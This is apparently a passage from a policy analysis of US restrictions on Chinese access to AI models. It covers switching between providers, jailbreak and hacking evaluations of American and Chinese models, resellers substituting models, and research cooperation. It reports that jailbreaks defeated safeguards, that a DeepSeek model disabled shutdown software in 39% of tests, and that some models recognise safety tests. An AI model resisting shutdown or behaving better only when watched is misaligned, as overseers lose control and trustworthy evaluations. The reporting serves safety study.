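However, Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were. They assigned forks made during hours 0 through 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States, so the "Chinese" series covers 18 of 24 hours. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which those hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. The "Chinese" series therefore probably started with more forks. If so, the same percentage increase everywhere would add more forks to it than to the U.S. series.

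DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the chip rules, and a popular Chinese model would have increased interest in language-model projects regardless of US policy. The comparison with unrelated projects cannot remove an effect like that. Developers also forked American open models, so a fork is not necessarily a move to a Chinese supplier. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, and the evidence supports no more than that. The result also concerns restrictions on chips, since none of the four events cut off anyone's access to a model.

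OpenAI's July 2024 block on China would be a closer test of whether restrictions move users to other providers. Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were already courting the affected developers, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many switched and how many found another way to reach OpenAI. OpenRouter's figures provide only limited evidence. Chinese open-weight models still had a tiny share there several months after the block, so it evidently did not prompt developers outside China to rush to Chinese models. Developers in China could buy directly from Alibaba or Zhipu, and those purchases would not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

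### Excluded firms and third-country users

The directive is weak evidence of how Chinese-owned firms respond to Anthropic's ownership rule. Users affected by the directive lost one model, Fable, for 19 days and could keep using the rest of Claude. Fable was only three days old, so few businesses had built anything that relied on it. A Chinese-owned office in Singapore loses every Claude model, with no date for their return, and is much more likely to need another provider. But the ownership rule affects far fewer customers, and they had good alternatives before it existed.

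Some of the excluded firms kept using Claude, as with the accounts at Ant and the reimbursed subscriptions at ByteDance. Others could go to OpenAI or Google, which would still monitor them for misuse. The critics' main worry applies only to firms that switched to a less careful supplier or ran their own copies of a model such as Qwen. There are no public figures on how many firms chose each option, and Anthropic may not know either, because customers can close an account without saying where they are going.

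A third-country customer, such as a bank in São Paulo, can still buy Claude under the ownership rule, so it would leave only if it feared losing access later. The June directive gave it reason to fear that. Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would look at models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Saif Khan, who supports chip controls, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

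Governments' responses were more mixed. The European Union used the directive to argue for digital sovereignty, and the founder of Upstage, a South Korean developer, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible, but neither asked for Chinese models. Japan considered getting help with its cyber defences from OpenAI, which would replace one American supplier with another. In the weeks after the directive, the State Department also announced that 35 countries had signed its declaration on building with American AI. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology.

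He may be right, because a worried customer doesn't have to leave immediately. *Quantitative Analysis* describes how some advisers told companies to keep a second model ready in case the first became unavailable. A bank that does this may still send nearly all its work to Claude, so its preparations would barely show in traffic or spending. But it could switch within hours if Washington issued another order, so the next suspension might move many more users than the one in June.

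Anthropic's own rule probably adds little to this fear, because the bank can see from the terms that they do not exclude it. The directive was different, because nothing the bank could have read on 11 June would have warned it. But a buyer who already distrusts American suppliers may not care much about the difference between the two.

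## Whether the other providers are less careful

A hacker who loses access to Claude and downloads a Chinese model may get one that refuses less often but does worse work. The effect on safety depends on how often each model answers harmful requests and how useful its answers are. Since 2025, government institutes and independent researchers have measured both, mostly for hacking.

### Capability and refusals

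In a joint UK AISI and CAISI test of exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the best American models scored 76%. Models earned points for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the target, and Kimi often got partway and stopped.

The institutes also ran a longer test, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest models finished it in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models started with access to it. Success therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, poorly protected company, but is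 little evidence that it could attack a well-defended bank.

Kimi's safeguards stopped none of this. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the results cannot show how often a public American model would have refused.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is better evidence on refusals, because CAISI left the American models' filters on for that part. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It usually refused even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. But it never refused to help with ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. The result on the longer tasks matters more, because a competent hacker would probably not announce a malicious purpose.

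GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a company that downloaded the model might. Z.ai's hosted service may refuse more of these questions.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI tested the version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that DeepSeek hosts. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. When the researchers used jailbreaks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time, and its answers were nearly as capable as usual. The three jailbreaks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. One had already circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. The paper does not report the same attacks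 on an American model, so its result alone does not show that American safeguards are stronger.

In 2025, CAISI used public jailbreaks to test older models from DeepSeek and American companies. It got detailed harmful answers from DeepSeek's models in 95% to 100% of tests and from the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

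UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered with the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It estimates that these models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders who can use the best hosted models now have roughly four to seven months to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

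### Evidence from outside the US government

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 directive. Commenting on the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A department that restricts China's access to AI has some interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, so its results need support from groups without that interest. UK AISI provides some, although Britain is an American ally, and FAR.AI provides more.

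Researchers in China, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, have also found that the leading American models are safer. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with standard harmful or biased prompts, then with established jailbreaks. The table gives the share of answers they classed as safe.

| Model | Developer's country | Standard prompts | Jailbreaks |
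|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 88% | 41% |
| Doubao 1.8 | China | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | China | 80% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | 67% | 46% |

The gap between the two countries is much smaller here than in CAISI's 2025 test. GPT-5.2 did best but failed on nearly half the jailbreaks. Grok did worse than either Chinese model on the standard prompts. The method may also have been slightly unfair to Qwen. For three of the five standard tests, the researchers used another Qwen model to discard easy prompts, which would tend to leave prompts that are hard for Qwen models.

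Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. However, when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. These tests concern human control of AI more than misuse, but they suggest that DeepSeek's safety training is improving and that results for its older models may soon be out of date.

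Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes similar findings by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, which gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for this kind of awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results make it look safer than it is.

The independent studies support CAISI's conclusion that the best American safeguards are stronger, but how much stronger varies with the model, the kind of request and the jailbreak.

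### Chinese rules and company policies

China regulates its AI developers. It requires a security assessment before a public launch, and developers must also file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Providers must display their filing numbers and are legally responsible for what their models produce, and the regulator can fine or suspend them. When Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026, federal review of new American models was voluntary, although California had a frontier-safety law in force.

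These rules may do little to stop a hacker in another country, because they cover services offered to the public, and someone who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi at home isn't using one. Some of the safety effort also goes into political content. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Moonshot could evidently shape its model's answers on the topics Chinese regulators were most likely to care about.

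Some official testing also covers more technical risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has run safety evaluations since April 2024 and works with a national industry alliance to recruit companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says the 2026 round includes a test of how autonomously AI can write code. The newsletter had earlier rated this programme the best of three Chinese ones for regular updates.

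Chinese companies publish less about their precautions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek an F. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that states which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. It relies heavily on public documents and a company survey, so a developer that takes precautions without describing them would get little credit.

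But these grades don't divide neatly by country. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last. On current harms, a category that includes test results and responses to incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, while Meta received a D-. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, was not among the nine companies graded.

The best American developers have weaknesses too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's testers found a single jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from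 checking whether the final version worked.

### Open weights or nationality?

The best American models are hosted, while the best-known Chinese ones are open-weight. Comparing Claude with Kimi therefore confuses the effect of where the developer is with the effect of whether users can download the model. Including American open-weight models and Chinese hosted ones in the comparison helps separate the two.

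*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared 11 open-weight models from China and the United States. On hate speech, the failure rates appear to be 2.4% for a Qwen model, 5.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss, 13.2% for Kimi K2.6, 16.8% for GLM-5.2, 26.4% for Google's Gemma 4 and 36.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 is old, but Gemma 4 is not, so age cannot explain the whole pattern. Among open-weight models, the Chinese ones are not consistently less careful, at least about hate speech, though hacking and biology could be different.

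CAISI's 2025 comparison points to a real difference between developers. The American models it evaluated, which included the open-weight gpt-oss as well as hosted models, as a group resisted public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's. Releasing a model's weights therefore need not make it easy to jailbreak. Open weights also don't explain DeepSeek's failure in FAR.AI's test. The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added filters or blocked a jailbreak that was already public, as OpenAI does on its servers.

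But a developer's diligence matters much less once a determined attacker has the weights and can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore describes its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Attackers can remove gpt-oss's refusals too. In CAISI's late-2025 tests, gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking on one set of hacking tasks (49.5% to 40%) and lost on another (42.2% to 50.5%), so a hacker who wanted to avoid monitoring could have chosen either.

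So the developer's nationality matters most for people who don't try hard to defeat a model's safeguards. For skilled and persistent attackers, it matters most whether they can download the model. Chinese models still matter to them because the strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and Kimi K3 did better at hacking a month later.

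A Chinese company that hosts its own model could also monitor its customers. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some useful systems for responding to incidents, but it praises only OpenAI for regular public reports on malicious users. If a Chinese provider caught a state security officer misusing its model, it would probably have little freedom to publish the case.

### What attackers use

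In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a significant rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools, originally built to help organisations test their own defences, with cheap, effective open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or made services unavailable.

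The attackers could find familiar kinds of flaws more quickly, cheaply and persistently than before, but they were not exploiting new kinds. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the increase coincided with the appearance of free automated testing tools, so AI models may not be the only cause.

Some states also use open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work instead of building their own.

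This is good evidence that attackers use open models to do real damage, but weaker evidence for displacement, since the agency's reported findings do not show that these attackers had lost access to Claude or ChatGPT. Many may have chosen open models for their price. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, someone looking for weak points in thousands of companies might prefer DeepSeek even if it failed much more often.

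Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued in July that Chinese open models did not yet seem able to do much damage. That may still be true of attacks that need the most advanced exploits, where Kimi never gained full control, but the British findings suggest that many attackers do not need exploits that advanced.

### A hypothetical calculation

A simple calculation shows when blocking malicious users would reduce harm. The numbers are hypothetical, although the tests suggest their rough size.

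Suppose malicious users send 100 harmful requests to a hosted American model. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *s* is the share of these requests that the safeguarded American model answers.
- *a* is the share that the alternative model would answer.
- *c* is the alternative's capability relative to the American model.
- *q* is the share of blocked users who switch to the alternative.

Suppose an answer from the American model does one unit of harm and an answer from the less capable alternative does *c* units. Without a block, the average harm per request is *s*. With a block, it is *q* × *a* × *c*, where *q* is the share of users who switch to the alternative and *a* is the share of their requests that it answers. Blocking therefore reduces harm if *q* × *a* × *c* is less than *s*.

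Let *s* be 0.1 and *a* be 0.9, which are close to the results of CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. Let *c* be 0.42, the ratio of Kimi K3's exploit score to the American average that The Decoder reported. Measuring capability without the American filters is appropriate because *s* already accounts for them.

Without a block, the 100 requests do 10 units of harm. If every user switched, the requests would do 100 × 0.9 × 0.42, or 37.8 units. The break-even value of *q* is 10 divided by 37.8, or about 0.26. Harm falls to 7.6 units if 20% of users switch and rises to 15.1 if 40% do.

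The result changes a great deal with the kind of user and the alternative:

| Hypothetical case | *s* | *a* | *c* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 replaces one of the best American models | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 replaces Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| A simple attack that both models do equally well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The user moves to an equally capable and careful provider | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
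| A skilled attacker whom safeguards do not stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 | None |

In the second case, *c* comes from CAISI's exploit scores of 21.4 for GLM-5.2 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. This comparison is more realistic for most hackers, who could never use the strongest unreleased or restricted American models. The fourth case roughly describes a user who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, if the two companies' safeguards are about equally good. Harm cannot rise in that case, even if everyone switches.

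For the skilled attacker, *s* equals *a*, so the condition becomes *q* × *c* < 1. This holds at any *q* as long as the alternative is weaker, so blocking this attacker always helps. They would get just as many answers from either model, but better ones from the American model. Blocking is most likely to backfire with an unskilled person who wants to do something simple, because the American safeguards would usually have stopped that person and an open model is good enough for the job.

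This favours restrictions aimed at state hackers, who are usually skilled, but they are also good at getting around blocks. The calculation assumes that everyone blocked either switches to another provider or gives up. If half of them get back into the American model, the block changes the behaviour of only the other half. The break-even share among that half is still 26%, but any benefit or harm is half as large.

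The calculation also leaves out monitoring. Suppose monitoring prevents a share *m* of the harm that skilled attackers would otherwise do with the American model. Blocking them then helps only if *q* × *c* is less than 1 − *m*. If they all switched and *c* were 0.42, letting them stay would be better only if monitoring prevented more than 58% of the harm. Judging by the 2025 espionage campaign, that would be hard to achieve. Monitoring could be much more effective against slower or clumsier users.

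A single value of *c* is also a crude summary, because *c* varies by task and over time. It would be zero for the browser exploits, in which American models gained full control and Kimi gained none, and close to 1 for guessing weak passwords. *c* also ignores price, so a cheap model that an attacker can run 70 times may do more harm than its score suggests. If open models catch up with today's hosted ones in four to seven months, a block that helps now could soon do harm, unless the hosted models improve just as quickly.

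Nobody has a good estimate of *q* for malicious users, since the available evidence on switching mostly concerns ordinary customers. The relevant share also excludes people who were already using an open model, because a block does not change what they do. The calculation counts only malicious users, so it leaves out the burden on harmless customers such as the payroll office in Singapore.

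## Whether restrictions divide safety research

Restrictions can also affect safety researchers, who may be unable to test American models or to publish and meet at the same conferences as American colleagues. Some may leave laboratories whose policies they dislike, or stop trusting results from the other country. Of these problems, rules like Anthropic's directly cause only the loss of access for testing. Sanctions, visas and politics contribute heavily to the others, so it is hard to say how much of any division comes from restricting models.

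### Testing models through resellers

A researcher in Beijing can't open a Claude account to test whether a new jailbreak works on it. She can study an open-weight model instead, which is better for some work. Research on a model's internal workings requires its weights, which Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so the ownership rule doesn't affect that research. But testing an open-weight model won't show her how Claude behaves. The Fudan-led team that compared American and Chinese safeguards tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok but not Claude, though the restriction may not be the reason.

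Some researchers buy access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is. Of 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, 92 used a language model's API, and 21 of those 92 (23%) sent requests to at least one reseller. Zhang and colleagues then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses and found more papers and resellers, bringing the totals to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of these papers' authors worked in places like China, where some American models are not on sale.

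Regional restrictions are only part of the explanation, because resellers also charge less and accept Chinese payment services. Both conferences had chosen their papers before OpenAI's block took effect in July 2024. The original 21 projects therefore probably reflect OpenAI's older policy of not selling in China and cannot be a response to Anthropic's ownership rule.

Buyers often did not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, comparing their answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the model failed this identity check, and in three more its answers were unusually far from the official model's. Two resellers that advertised GPT-5 seemed to supply a small Chinese GLM model. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly rejected honest sellers 3% of the time, which would mean fewer than one false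 rejection in 24 tests on average.

Some substitutions were mild. Two resellers seemed to supply Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who asked for the older 2.0. Four of the 11 failures involved DeepSeek models, which researchers in China can buy directly, so dishonest resellers are not only a problem for people American companies refuse to serve.

A substitution matters for safety research because a paper may attribute one model's behaviour to another. In one jailbreak test, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone relying on a reseller would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it is. With GPT-5 mini, one reseller's version looked slightly more harmful than the real model. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

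This is fairly direct evidence that refusing to sell to researchers can make their results less reliable. But Zhang and colleagues audited only three services and did not rerun earlier papers' experiments, so the number of wrong conclusions is unknown. Most of the 187 papers are probably not about safety. Authors could also easily avoid some of the harm by disclosing which service they used, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

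### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the authors' institutions for every accepted paper. They found that China presented more papers than the United States and that Tsinghua University was the top contributor, ahead of Google, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

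The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and has to obey American sanctions law. The handbook it published on 23 March 2026 for that year's conference ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

Reports disagreed about which organisations this meant, probably because the handbook was inconsistent. The clause quoted in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* mentions only Specially Designated Nationals, a US Treasury list often used against militants and drug traffickers. NeurIPS had already excluded people on that list. But the handbook also linked to a government search tool that covers many other restrictions. If the rule included all of those,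 it excluded companies such as Huawei, a former conference sponsor, and the chipmaker SMIC, as Reuters reported. It might also have excluded some universities that are on American trade blacklists.

Chinese professional societies responded quickly. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference.

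NeurIPS withdrew the rule later that day, four days after publishing it, and said that only the Treasury list applied, as Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. That is believable because the clause and the link didn't match, though the boycott calls probably sped up the correction.

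The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not reverse its own decision. It had also said that it would no longer recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its projects, and The Wire China found in April that it was keeping to this. The penalty was narrower than some reports implied, because CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a national society had evaluated it fairly.

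*AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that at least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee reviews. A Chinese scientist who had held that job told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers, fearing that doing so would seem "politically incorrect" in China and hurt their careers.

It is less clear whether overall participation changed. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and its organising committee still includes people from Peking University and Ant, so a mass withdrawal looks unlikely. But that figure covers workshop proposals rather than papers, and the announcement does not give the proposers' countries. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and nobody seems to have published a count of its papers by country.

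Such a count would be hard to interpret, because China's share at leading conferences has been rising. The South China Morning Post reported that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another large conference, in April 2026. Researchers had submitted those papers before the NeurIPS dispute. If China's share at NeurIPS stayed level in 2026, some Chinese researchers could still have stayed away.

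The broad rule would probably have excluded few safety papers even if NeurIPS had kept it. The companies most often named in reports, such as Huawei, SMIC and the camera maker Hikvision, are not known mainly for safety research, and the conference covers all of machine learning. The more lasting harm may be that Chinese institutions now have a reason to build up their own venues. The Wire China's source said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how the conferences could become more competitive. If safety researchers in the two countries stopped attending the same conferences, they would have fewer chances to find mistakes in each other's work.

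The dispute is only indirect evidence about restrictions on models. NeurIPS was trying to comply with sanctions law, and Anthropic's terms don't require conferences to exclude anyone. But it illustrates how institutions can exclude more people than a rule requires for fear of breaking it, much as American banks withdrew Claude from their Hong Kong staff. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

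### Researchers inside American laboratories

The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals interfered with safety work more directly. It locked Anthropic's own foreign staff out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Foreign safety researchers could still study older models, but unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear in the newest and most capable ones. Taken literally, the order also covered UK AISI's testers.

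The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and it isn't known how much safety work it delayed. A longer order of this kind could do serious harm, because American laboratories depend heavily on people from abroad. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, of the research centre Carnegie China, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Only 34% of those working in the United States had earned their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

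Restrictions may also drive away researchers who keep their access. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. In a post on his personal website, he attributed about 40% of his decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, including its description of the country as an adversarial nation. He said he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with that description too. His other reasons involved internal matters he did not discuss.

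Yao objected to how Anthropic talked about China, and the company could change its language without selling anything to Chinese-owned firms. He also moved to another American frontier developer, so the United States did not lose a researcher. One resignation cannot show how many others feel the same way, or how many Chinese researchers never apply to Anthropic because of its policy.

### Measured effects of earlier tension

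Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Changing Terms of US–Sino Research Collaboration* describes how American universities and funding agencies have been tightening their rules on work with China since 2018, when the government made research security a priority. The effects of this tightening are easier to measure than those of the more recent restrictions on AI models.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers the years from 2016 to 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American PhD programme, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Scientists in China began to cite American research much less, but American scientists did not cite Chinese research any less. The average productivity of researchers in China did not seem to suffer, while that of ethnically Chinese scientists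 in the United States fell by 2% to 6%.

These results cover science and engineering in general, and the likely causes include visa problems and anti-Chinese sentiment, which a developer's terms of service do not create. The fall in citations is the most relevant finding for AI safety. If Chinese researchers follow American work less closely, fewer of them will learn of a useful safety method, even when anyone can download the paper. The effect may be weaker in AI because Chinese laboratories have strong commercial reasons to keep up with American research, but those reasons apply more to papers on building better models than to papers on controlling them.

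Joint research in AI has also declined. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between Chinese and American AI researchers peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. That was three years before the first major chip controls and five years before OpenAI's block, so neither can have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

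There is less evidence on safety papers. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But their last complete year of data was 2022, before OpenAI's 2024 block and Anthropic's ownership rule. They also found that most of the American safety research they counted had no foreign co-authors. Most American safety research could therefore continue much as before if joint papers with China stopped, although researchers in each country might still learn less from those in the other.

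Chinese researchers have also become less likely to work in the United States. Ma and Yang studied 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40% of the total. Of these, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in the United States fell from 32% to 21%, although their number rose as the conference grew. Ma and Yang attribute the lower share to better job prospects in China and tighter American visa rules, according to Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*.

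Access restrictions probably did little to cause that shift, but they harm research more because of it. Two in five of the authors whom Ma and Yang traced now work in a country where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its models. Any who want to test those models for safety problems have to find a foreign partner, use a reseller or study something else.

Some distrust between researchers would remain even if Anthropic sold Claude to everyone in China, because China's national network for AI safety research includes bodies with direct government ties. Western researchers may therefore wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's position, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) points out.

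### Cooperation that has continued

Supporters of restriction can point out that Chinese and American researchers still meet, read each other's papers and use each other's open-weight models. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay describes several unofficial channels. Leading scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.

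The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019. They also wrote a glossary of how each country defines AI terms used in national security, and updated it in January 2026. In mid-2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Li thinks these channels survived worsening relations partly because private foundations paid for much of the work, so neither government could end it by withdrawing support.

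Li says that cooperation on AI governance research intensified during President Trump's second term. This can be consistent with the decline in joint papers because the two concern different groups. The dialogues involve a fairly small circle of senior people, while joint papers depend on thousands of researchers, many of them students. Li mostly lists meetings and publications, with no count from earlier years, which is better evidence that cooperation survived than that it grew.

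The dialogues show that restrictions on chips and models have not stopped experts from talking, but talking is a poor substitute for joint experiments. Experts can sign a statement about deception without having tested the same model. Li also acknowledges that the work seldom reaches policymakers in Washington.

### What rivals can share

Whether less cooperation is bad for safety depends on what the researchers would have shared. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research:

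| Area | Example | Main risks of cooperating with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or one side plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments and companies push for standards that favour themselves |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | The rival uses it to build more capable models, or plants a flaw in it |
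| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons | The tests reveal sensitive national security information |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. A rival who learns how to measure the computing power used in training learns almost nothing about how to train a better model. The parties can also agree in advance on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, specified which sensors surveillance aircraft could carry. To guard against planted flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find weaknesses in them.

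Protocols mostly record common knowledge, so sharing them reveals few secrets. Two countries could adopt the same definition of an AI incident without sending each other any models or data. Infrastructure is riskier to share because most of it has many uses. A cluster of chips that runs safety experiments can also train a more dangerous model. Sharing some software for organising tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect, gives away much less.

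Anthropic's ownership rule barely affects the two areas where cooperation is easier. A Chinese expert doesn't need a Claude account to help write an incident-reporting standard or design a way to check a data centre. The rule interferes mainly with evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues rank among the harder areas to share. So it probably hinders useful cooperation less than one would expect from the number of researchers it excludes.

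But Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and many evaluations do not involve weapons. A test of whether Claude tries to prevent its shutdown would reveal no military secrets. Chinese researchers who cannot run that test have to rely on results from Anthropic or an allied government. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept such results as the basis for an agreement on frontier models unless its own scientists can check them.

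## Rules that restrict by owner, by use or by safety test

Many people in this dispute would refuse some customers or some uses, rather than allow open sale or impose a blanket ban, but they disagree about which criteria to use. A supplier could consider where a customer is, who owns it, whether a government has put it on a restricted list, whether it can prove its identity, what it does with the model, or how capable the model is. Every one of these tests would exclude some harmless customers and admit some dangerous ones.

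| Test | Harmless users it excludes | Dangerous users it misses | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | American bankers in Hong Kong, dissidents in Shanghai | Anyone with a foreign server, reseller or subsidiary | Low, since software can check internet addresses |
| Ownership | The payroll office in Singapore | Spies with false names, and people Beijing can pressure without owning their employer | High where shareholder records are secret |
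| Government list | Harmless divisions of listed companies | Companies the government has not listed | Low for the supplier, higher for the government that has to investigate |
| Verified identity and purpose | People without accepted documents, small organisations nobody has vetted | Approved customers who lie or resell access | High, since staff have to review applications |
| Type of use | Security staff whose defensive work looks like hacking | Users who split harmful work into innocent-looking pieces | High, since filters need constant updating and investigators |
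| Capability of the model | Defenders who need the strongest model | People whose harmful work needs only an ordinary model | Testing each new model and revising the threshold |

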